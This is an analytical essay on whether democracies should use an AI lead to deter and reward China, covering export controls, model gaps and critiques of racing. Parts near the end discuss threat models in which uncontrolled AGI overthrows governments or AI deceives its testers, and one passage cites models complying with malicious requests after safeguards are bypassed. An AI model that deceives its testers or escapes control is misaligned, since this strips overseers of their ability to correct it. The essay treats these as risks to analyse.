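# Advanced AI as deterrent and inducement in great-power rivalry

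## The question, the terms and where the United States and China stand

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some strategists want the United States and other democracies to use this technology as an instrument of foreign policy. They argue that a large enough lead in AI would deter rival states by making the consequences of an attack too severe, and that democracies could reward rivals that show restraint or reform their political systems with a share of AI's benefits, such as new medicines and faster growth. The question is whether democracies should use AI this way, and how fast they should build and deploy it when nobody yet knows how to make it reliably safe.

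Supporters of the entente strategy want a coalition of democracies to gain the lead in AI, use it to deter rivals and offer AI's benefits to states that cooperate. Opponents of racing reply that a bid for decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dictate terms to every rival, would provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Advocates of pacing would limit how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The camps overlap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues for a democratic lead partly on the grounds that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. The restrictions it recommends would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, holds that no government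 has a clear idea of what winning the race would look like.

### Threats, rewards and promises

Deterrence means preventing an action by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they gain. During the Cold War, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin that could never have held the city. The troops were there to ensure that a Soviet attack would kill American soldiers and so risk war with the United States.

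Compellence is the use of threats to make a state change what it is already doing. In October 1962, the United States imposed a naval blockade on Cuba and threatened stronger action to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had installed there.

An inducement is a benefit that one state offers another in exchange for a change in the other's behaviour. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors, and in return North Korea froze the older reactors that could produce plutonium for bombs.

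An assurance is a credible promise that a state that complies will avoid the threatened punishment and receive the reward. President Kennedy gave one when he pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Without that pledge, removing the missiles would have left Cuba exposed to the invasion they were partly there to prevent.

A rough inequality shows how the four fit together. A government has reason to meet a demand when

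$$(p - q)H + rB > L$$

Here $H$ is the harm the other side threatens, $p$ is the chance of suffering it after refusing, and $q$ is the chance of suffering it even after complying. $B$ is the benefit on offer, $r$ is the chance that it arrives, and $L$ is whatever the government gives up by complying. Threats affect $p$ and $H$, inducements affect $B$, and assurance affects $q$ and $r$. If $q$ is as large as $p$, the threat gives no reason to comply, however large $H$ is. A growing lead in AI could raise both $H$ and $q$, because a state that expects to grow stronger cannot easily bind itself not to exploit its strength later (the commitment problem).

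Backing a demand for political reform with threats is compellence, since it tells a government to change how it rules. Such a demand also makes $L$ much larger. A government that refrains from attacking its neighbour keeps everything it had and can say it never planned to attack, whereas reform has to happen in public. Competitive elections and courts that can rule against the ruling party would put its leaders' offices at risk, and perhaps their wealth and liberty. The benefits on offer would go mostly to the population, so a cure for a common cancer may matter less to a ruling party than losing its monopoly on power.

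Such a demand also has no clear end point. American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, but there is no comparable way to establish that a country has become free enough, and the side making the demand can always ask for more. Offering a reward for reform without a threat is inducement rather than compellence. It feels less like an ultimatum, but the rulers would give up just as much by agreeing. A threat strong enough to prevent an invasion of Taiwan could therefore be far too weak to bring about a contested election in Beijing.

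### What it means to deploy AI against a rival

"Deploying AI" against a rival can mean four quite different things, and arguments for one of them are often poor arguments for another.

The most literal use of AI in great-power rivalry is military and cyber. AI systems can select targets, steer drones or break into computer networks. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese systems, including models from the company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects that a state will be able to field a new AI capability within weeks.

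A state can also use a lead without attacking anything, by letting a rival government see it and revise its estimate of how a war would go. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. A lead must provoke roughly this reaction to deter a rival. A model cannot deter anyone if a company keeps it entirely secret, but demonstrating it shows the rival what to copy and what to defend.

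The AI goods that a country can offer or withhold in trade include chips, access to models, and products that AI has helped to create, such as drugs. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI models to another country. Offering AI goods in return for better behaviour remains mostly a proposal. Neither offering nor withholding gives much leverage when the rival can make the goods, buy them elsewhere or download them.

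Finally, a democracy could use AI to get information past a rival's censors. It might translate foreign reporting in bulk, reword it faster than filters can adapt, or give people inside the country private access to a capable model. Radio Free Europe, which broadcast into the Soviet bloc despite constant jamming, is the obvious precedent. This is neither a threat nor a conditional reward, because the democracy is addressing the population and asking nothing of the rival government. A government that depends on censorship would still regard it as an attack that would continue however well the government behaved on other matters, so $q$ would rise.

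A company develops a model by training and testing it, and deploys it by putting it to work for customers, an army or its own researchers. After developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose to give only a few partners access. Computing capacity can also limit deployment. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because it could not run enough copies to meet demand. The distinction between development and deployment also matters for pacing, because a rule that delayed only public release would leave a company free to use its strongest model in-house, including to help build the next one.

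### Models: a gap of months

Most public estimates of China's position compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's services. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), measures how much earlier a public closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December 3, the leading model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

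The size of the gap depends a good deal on the date used to measure it. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day each day since. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. Counting from then gives 52 days, which is arguably a fairer measure of what a Chinese company can build. On a different index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, ahead of every rival except Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.2 then came out on November 9 and moved the frontier again.

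The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity, the field closest to military use. In *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in October. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests, and they published their estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

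The table also includes results from government testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has assessed several Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered two of them in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December. For CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag is the time between the release of the closed model and the release of the Chinese model that matched it.

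| Ability | Open-weight model | Date of estimate | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| General | Average of the best since January | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | about 3 months | Raschka |
| Cyber | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | about 4 months | CAISI |
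| Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Cyber | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 4 to 5 months | AISI |

This spread reflects both real differences between the models and the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. Public scores may therefore make the trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are.

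The largest omission from these estimates is unreleased models. Raschka says laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true American frontier could be well ahead of the public one. China's could also be ahead of what is public, since Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. The estimates also don't measure what strategists mean by a lead, which is the time a follower will need to match what the leader can do now. Every figure in the table measures how long ago the leader could do what the follower does today. The two agree only if both sides keep advancing at their present pace.

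A lag in months also does not measure how much damage the follower can do. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind on Epoch's index, but in an experiment described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help. It worked from security fixes that had not yet reached users, and each attack cost about $1,000.

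Anthropic believes tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. No estimate in the table comes close to that, so the entente strategy relies on a lead that democracies would first have to create.

### Compute and adoption

The American advantage is much larger in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI derived those shares from customs records and included the chips that China makes for itself.

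China's share is lower when measured by ownership rather than location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may be numerous. Epoch cites one estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Because companies rent computing power across borders, neither location nor ownership is enough to determine who is using a chip or for what.

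The gap may well widen. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of computing power the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. At that rate, new chips soon make up most of the total, so a country that falls behind in production quickly loses share.

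Chinese models lag American ones by only three to eight months despite a sevenfold difference in compute. Anthropic attributes this to the talent of Chinese researchers, gaps in the export controls, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has an interest in the last two explanations because it wants tighter controls and protection from copying, but they may still be right.

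Adoption, the extent to which firms, public agencies and armies use AI, is the hardest of the three to compare because it has no common unit. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by integrating them faster into its economy and security services, which is an aim of Beijing's AI+ Initiative. The company also says that businesses use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Such counts probably miss a lot of use, since a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not report it. Open weights also let Moonshot get around its shortage of chips, because other organisations can host its models. When one of Moonshot's Kimi models runs in a Virginia data centre, it adds to China's reach in the world market, but the chips it runs on count as American compute.

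## The case for a democratic lead used as threat and reward

The entente strategy became known through *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published in October 2024. The strategy fills only a few paragraphs, and most of the essay's 15,000 words are about what AI could do for health, prosperity and everyday life. Amodei is far less hopeful about war and government. He sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy or peace, because it can also improve an autocrat's propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at least ten times as fast as a person.

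### From chips to an "eternal 1991"

The plan begins with a coalition of democracies securing its AI supply chain, training bigger models on more chips as fast as it can, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. These steps should give the coalition a clear lead. Amodei says even a temporary lead would count.

The coalition then uses its lead to build "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. As the carrot, it offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries, provided that they support its strategy to promote democracy. He likens this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. North (2025), a commentator on the essay, suspects that programme was a disappointment. Each country that accepts the offer leaves the remaining adversaries more isolated. Eventually they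 face a stronger coalition and have no share in the new medicines and growth, so they are better off accepting too.

The terms Amodei gives differ between countries, though he describes them as the same bargain. Countries that join early support the promotion of democracy. The last holdouts must "give up competing with democracies", which a government could do while remaining a one-party state. He does not say whether China would have to cut its armed forces, stop building frontier AI or hold elections, and its leaders would find some of these much harder to accept than others.

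Amodei hopes the plan, if it works, will lead to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, leaving the United States without a military equal, and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama was arguing at the time that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as a form of government. Amodei wants that moment to last, but he says little about how a temporary lead would become permanent. The obvious mechanism is that the leader's AI helps build better AI, so followers never catch up. However, Amodei writes in a footnote to the same essay that he expects this effect to be smaller than readers might imagine.

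Military and economic superiority would still leave autocracies intact at home, so Amodei adds an information campaign. Democracies would use their better AI to counter hostile propaganda and provide channels that autocracies lack the skill to block or monitor. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević and has written about how to break a dictator's hold on a population. He also expects better health and education to make people less inclined to support authoritarian leaders. He hedges all of this heavily, calling the strategy his "current guess" and noting that American policymakers once wrongly expected trade to liberalise China.

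Amodei says in a footnote that "entente" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, which lays out roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper with that title. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), also credits the term to Amodei and RAND, and reports that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". In a more recent RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a quite different strategy, in which the United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course the technology takes. They say it is not a strategy for winning the race to advanced AI.

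### Corr: peace first, then democracy

Amodei's essay does not name any territory that a rival should leave alone. Three months later, in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political scientist Anders Corr (2025) proposed offering China civilian goods and services improved by AI, but only if Beijing stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship. He hopes that citizens who could read freely about democracy would build a movement strong enough to win reforms for themselves.

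Corr also suggests asking Beijing directly for democratic reform. If AI's benefits are as great as some people expect, he thinks this would not be much more to ask, and Beijing might even lift its censorship voluntarily in exchange. He wants the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force and begin within months, with Taiwan and South Korea closely involved because they make so many of the chips.

The first demand is the most practical part of the plan. Foreign governments can count warships near Taiwan and patrols on the Indian border, so they could check whether Beijing was complying and withdraw the goods if it was not. But Corr has published the second stage along with the first, so a Chinese leader could read that if Beijing left Taiwan alone, a foreign campaign to end the party's control of information would follow. That gives Beijing a reason to turn down an offer it might otherwise accept.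 The claim that reform is a small extra request is also hard to believe, because the rulers themselves would lose much more by it than by meeting the first demand.

Corr's plan also requires an enormous lead. He assumes that democracies gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and that this AI may eventually contain a million times more knowledge than today's science. With Chinese models a few months behind, Beijing could expect to make most of the promised goods itself before long.

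### Aschenbrenner: military dominance and a margin for safety

A few months before Amodei, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a version of the idea of offering autocracies AI's benefits in exchange for peace, although Corr believed Amodei was the first to publish it. The proposal appears in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), but he emphasizes force. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, to do a century's worth of military research in less than a decade, which would let whoever has it dominate those without it.

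Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition had roughly as many troops but technology that was 20 to 30 years better. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

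The arithmetic behind this is simple. If research runs $c$ times faster than normal, a lead of $t$ years is worth about

$$T = c \times t$$

years of ordinary military progress. A century in a decade makes $c$ equal to 10, so a lead of two to three years gives the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in Iraq. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be worth 10 to 20 years. The present gap of about three months between the best public models would be worth two and a half. All of these figures assume that factories, testing and training keep up with the laboratory, and the first two of those are slow today.

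Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent too. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming warhead. These are conjectures about technology that nobody has built. His argument also goes well beyond deterrence as Cold War strategists understood it, because a state that could disarm every rival with little harm to itself could do much more than discourage an attack.

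The lead is also meant to give its holder time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expects moments when a developer should stop for perhaps six months to check that it can still control its systems, or move much of its compute from improving models to making them safe. A developer with a two-year lead could "cash in" some of that time, but one with a two-month lead would not dare. He doubts that a treaty would work instead, because each side would know that the other might gain an overwhelming advantage within months by secretly breaking it.

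However, a coalition cannot use the same months of its lead for both purposes. If its rival kept going at the same speed, a coalition that started 24 months ahead and stopped for six would have an 18-month lead left for deterrence. Starting from today's three-month lead, the same pause would leave it three months behind.

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading dangerous AI. In return, it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. He does not ask for elections or a free press, and a campaign to break Chinese censorship would presumably violate the guarantee. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of strategic positions, assigns Amodei and Aschenbrenner to the same doctrine, in which democracies first get ahead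 and then press others to accept limits, with democratic reform as a possible extra demand. Both men do propose that sequence, but democratic reform would matter more to the Chinese Communist Party than any other term.

The offer may come too late to prevent the last-ditch sabotage it is partly meant to head off. Aschenbrenner warns that before one side has pulled irreversibly ahead, there will be a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters. His deal would come at the end of that period, but a government considering sabotage would need to hear the terms and believe them while it could still act. It would also have to trust a guarantee from a country that, by Aschenbrenner's own account, it could no longer defeat in a war.

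### From sharing benefits to containing autocracies

By 2026 Amodei had stopped mentioning rewards for rivals. On January 26 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay about AI's dangers that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to his earlier essay about its benefits. He opposes selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese government, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He would supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies, which could use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He argues that a democratic coalition with the strongest AI could then contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

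The case for a lead has become more defensive and rather more frightening. Amodei points out that dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, and that AI could replace them. He is no longer sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country from a rival with much better AI, for some of the reasons that made Aschenbrenner confident that AI could defeat them. He now takes a runaway lead seriously as a possibility, because each generation of AI can help design the next. He thinks even an equal balance between blocs would be bad, because each autocracy could still use its AI to make itself impossible to overthrow.

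That last argument leaves little room for a settlement. If AI lets a one-party state control its population permanently, a China that kept the peace with its neighbours and followed every safety rule would still be a catastrophe for the people living there. Amodei mentions a stronger position, that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. He does not adopt it, but he calls for an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He also insists on limits on how democracies use AI at home.

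Amodei keeps the safety margin from Aschenbrenner's version. He would deny autocracies chips for a few years and let democracies use that time to build AI more carefully. In January he considered any substantial slowdown beyond this untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going, but by September he was calling for a slowdown himself.

Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 illustrates the argument with two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic prefers, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the gap still growing. Chinese companies sell AI to a few autocracies, while nearly everyone else builds on American systems. The lead gives democracies time to write the rules for AI, and better AI helps them fix the security flaws that Chinese hackers use to enter their networks.

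In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering models that are second-best but cheap. Chinese military hackers have got further into American infrastructure. The gap between models in this scenario matches the one in 2026, so Anthropic is asking its readers to see the present position as one that democracies must not accept.

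The paper covers deterrence in one sentence, calling an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Anthropic does not say which acts the lead would deter, or what the United States would do if China went ahead anyway. It says slightly more about leverage, which it expects to help the United States obtain Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also thinks talks on AI safety would go better from a position of strength. Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good.

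Anthropic warns that in a close race companies would neglect testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they are not evidence that a longer American lead would make American companies more careful, which is the claim that matters for the strategy.

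### What each version asks of China

| Text | Asked of China | Offered to China |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness (2024) | Nonproliferation and safety rules | Noninterference and a share of peaceful benefits |
| Amodei, October 2024 | An end to competition with democracies; perhaps support for democracy | All the benefits of AI and no war with a superior opponent |
| Corr, January 2025 | An end to aggression against its neighbours, then democracy | Civilian goods and services improved by AI |
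| Amodei, January 2026 | No bargain; democracies contain it and limit its AI repression | Nothing |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade | Unspecified incentives |

Aschenbrenner's terms would be the easiest for the Chinese leadership to accept, if it believed them, because they leave the party in power. Corr's would be the hardest. Amodei's first essay could be read as offering almost anything between the two, which may be why writers with such different aims have found it useful.

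Anthropic's 2026 paper has the most modest political aims of the later texts, perhaps because of its audience. It praises the Trump administration's programme for exporting American AI and asks Congress for specific laws, and neither purpose requires a plan to democratise China. The paper keeps the widening circle of 2024, but members now join by buying American AI, so the benefits that democracies were to distribute on political conditions have largely become an export. Anthropic expects each new customer to enlarge the coalition that sets the technology's norms, and the larger coalition to attract more customers and talent.

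### How export controls are meant to create the lead

The export controls are the main tool for widening the American lead. They work because a few companies in democratic countries control the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China can't buy those machines. Anthropic adds that China struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy.

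A company with fewer chips can train fewer large models, serve fewer customers and run fewer of the experiments that lead researchers to more efficient methods. Anthropic uses this last point to answer the common objection that scarcity will make Chinese researchers more inventive. It concedes that they have been inventive, but argues that better methods multiply the value of compute and do not replace it. A chip shortage should matter more as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems also need chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

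Chinese companies have several ways round the controls:

- **Smuggling.** Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China.
- **Offshore data centres.** American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its use from a distance. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia.
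- **Distillation.** Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies to collect their models' answers.
- **Chipmaking tools.** Chinese factories can still obtain some older deep ultraviolet machines, along with the servicing and maintenance that keep them running.

Anthropic calls the first two "illicit and evasive", but it also says the controls do not cover remote use of chips abroad, so stopping that would require a new rule as well as better enforcement. The company wants Washington to close these routes, spend more on enforcement and make clear in law that distillation of this kind is illegal. It argues that the measures would reinforce each other, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

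Executives at Chinese AI companies provide some of the best evidence that the export controls hurt those companies. Anthropic reports that several have named the shortage of compute as a chief constraint, and that one at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". They too have a reason to say so, because they would like to buy the chips.

In 2024, *Situational Awareness* expressed much less confidence that controls would be enough. Aschenbrenner thought China could build good AI chips with the older manufacturing process it already had, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. He expected electricity to become the tighter limit, and China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. Huawei's output has so far been too small to bear out his forecast about chips. He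 also expected China to steal the key algorithms, or a finished model, unless American laboratories greatly improved their security. That worry is harder to dismiss, and no restriction on chip sales can prevent such theft.

The controls can also work only temporarily. Amodei thinks China is determined to develop its own chip industry whether or not Americans sell to it, and he expects the controls to delay that by a few years at most. If he is right, the coalition would have to turn its lead into something more lasting within that time. Otherwise both sides would expect the deterrent to weaken, and Beijing could wait for that to happen.

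### What Anthropic stands to gain

The foreign policy that Anthropic favours would benefit its business. The controls it supports would hold back Chinese competitors that undercut it on price, and a government programme to export American AI would help it find customers.

People questioned AI companies' motives early on. Tegmark describes "scaling quickly" as code for racing to build human-level AI, and notes that tobacco and oil companies also produced creative arguments against regulation. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the interviewer, Froman, asked Amodei about the cynic's view that Anthropic's sense of mission is all marketing. Corr, an admirer, reported that Anthropic had raised $7.7 billion from investors including Google and Amazon and expected to reach about $1 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2024.

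There is evidence on the other side. Amodei lists AI companies, including his own by implication, among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power, and Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that impose duties on large developers like itself. He says people warned the company that supporting regulation and export controls would bring it unfavourable treatment. He also says its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it took these positions, so these positions don't seem to have hurt it much.

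Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the argument for controls wrong, and some people with nothing to sell accept it. That interest matters most where Anthropic also supplies the evidence. Only the company that runs a model can see which accounts are using it, so outsiders must rely largely on American developers to know how much Chinese laboratories copy. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, but they have a similar commercial interest.

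### The premises

The case for using a democratic lead as threat and reward needs most or all of the following to be true:

1. Powerful AI will arrive within a few years and give whoever leads in it a large military and economic advantage.
2. Democracies can extend their lead from a few months to a year or more, mainly by denying China compute, and can keep it long enough to use it.
3. A rival government that sees the lead will respond with restraint, and not with a preventive attack, sabotage or a crash programme of its own.
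4. The benefits on offer matter to the people who rule the rival state, and those rulers cannot get them elsewhere.
5. The rulers believe that if they comply, democracies will deliver the benefits and will not use their growing strength to remove them.
6. Democracies can move fast enough to stay ahead without losing control of the AI they build.
7. Democratic governments will not turn the same tools on their own citizens.
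8. Market democracies will keep the economic strengths that produced their lead, even as AI changes how economies work.

A coalition that wanted only to deter an invasion of Taiwan would not need the benefits, but Beijing would still have to believe that restraint would keep it safe. Aschenbrenner's deal requires the benefits and a very credible promise, but the party would have to give up much less than under Corr's plan. Corr's plan requires everything on the list, and Beijing would also have to accept the reward for peace knowing that the campaign against its censorship would come next. Losing control of the AI would defeat every version, whatever China did, because a government cannot use AI it does not control to threaten or bargain.

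## The case against racing for a decisive lead

Critics of racing accept much of what supporters of the entente strategy say about AI's power, but mostly dispute two of the strategy's premises: that a rival would respond to a growing lead with restraint, and that democracies could stay ahead without losing control of the AI they built. Max Tegmark made the best-known version of this case in *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's first essay.

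### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark thinks that if the West tries to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), China is virtually certain to try as well. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a person. He expects both sides to cut corners on safety to win, and therefore to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. The AI would then overthrow both the American and Chinese governments, so it would hardly matter which had finished first.

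He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because both sides lose massively if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. The United States was better off for having built the atomic bomb before Germany could. If the bomb had been certain to destroy whoever built it, the best policy would have been not to build it and to make sure that German physicists understood why.

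Tegmark's premise about China looks too strong. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not obviously suggest that it wants to get there first. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This suggests that some Chinese developers would pursue superintelligence whatever Washington did, although the plan is a company's and not the government's.

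The argument depends most on the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. Tegmark points out that forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, while research on controlling it had gone more slowly than many people expected. He thinks most of what companies call alignment teaches a model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and software tools, much as today's AI agents do, and thought research on controlling such hybrids barely existed.

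He challenged companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI, and he had an answer ready for any that claimed to have a secret one. A company that lost the race would much rather its competitor's AGI were under control, so it would have no reason to hide the method. (It might have one if the method also made its models more useful to customers.)

Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but are less certain of the danger. They quote a 2023 review that found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. In a survey from the same year, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These findings are alarming, but racing amounts to a suicide race only if loss of control is nearly certain. Some governments would take the gamble if the chance of losing control were one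 in ten.

### Controllable tools instead of general AI

Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI" as fast as they can. He defines it as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His examples include systems that help discover drugs, drive cars or improve energy storage. He also includes today's military AI, because commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. He thinks tools can provide almost everything that excites people about AI, and that AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for.

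National regulators would decide which systems were safe enough to sell, as they already do with drugs and aircraft. Low-risk tools would need little or no approval. The developer of an AGI would have to give a quantitative safety guarantee, just as jet engine makers must guarantee less than one failure in a million hours. The rules would cover development as well as sale, because an uncontrollable AGI could do damage before its release. This would give companies a strong commercial reason to work out how to control AGI.

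Tegmark expects the United States and China to regulate AI for the sake of their own citizens, as they already do with medicines, so the plan does not begin with a treaty. The two countries could align their standards afterwards and jointly press others to adopt them.

Tegmark's definition of a tool is hard to apply. It includes an agent that works for days without supervision if its developer can prove that the agent will stay under control, but excludes a simple chatbot if its developer can't prove this. Engineers can run a jet engine until it breaks and count the failures, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that an AI will deceive its testers. A regulator who applied the definition literally might have to ban most of the frontier models already on sale, while one who relaxed it would be relying on the developers' judgement, which Tegmark does not trust.

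### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark's argument will not persuade anyone who expects to solve the control problem in time. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to avoid this limitation by arguing from their opponents' assumptions, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their survival.

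If the United States raced for a decisive lead in superintelligence, a rival would have good reason to stop the project by force. China might not do so if it had not noticed what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States could try to work in secret, but its rivals could watch its data centres, electricity use and supply chains. China might also hold off if it expected to win, but it would expect to win only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

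The assumptions behind racing for a decisive lead also make loss of control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive lead probably requires a sudden jump in ability, because with gradual progress other countries would copy the advances or intervene before the leader was far enough ahead. Such a jump might make existing methods of control ineffective, and it would leave very little time to develop new ones.

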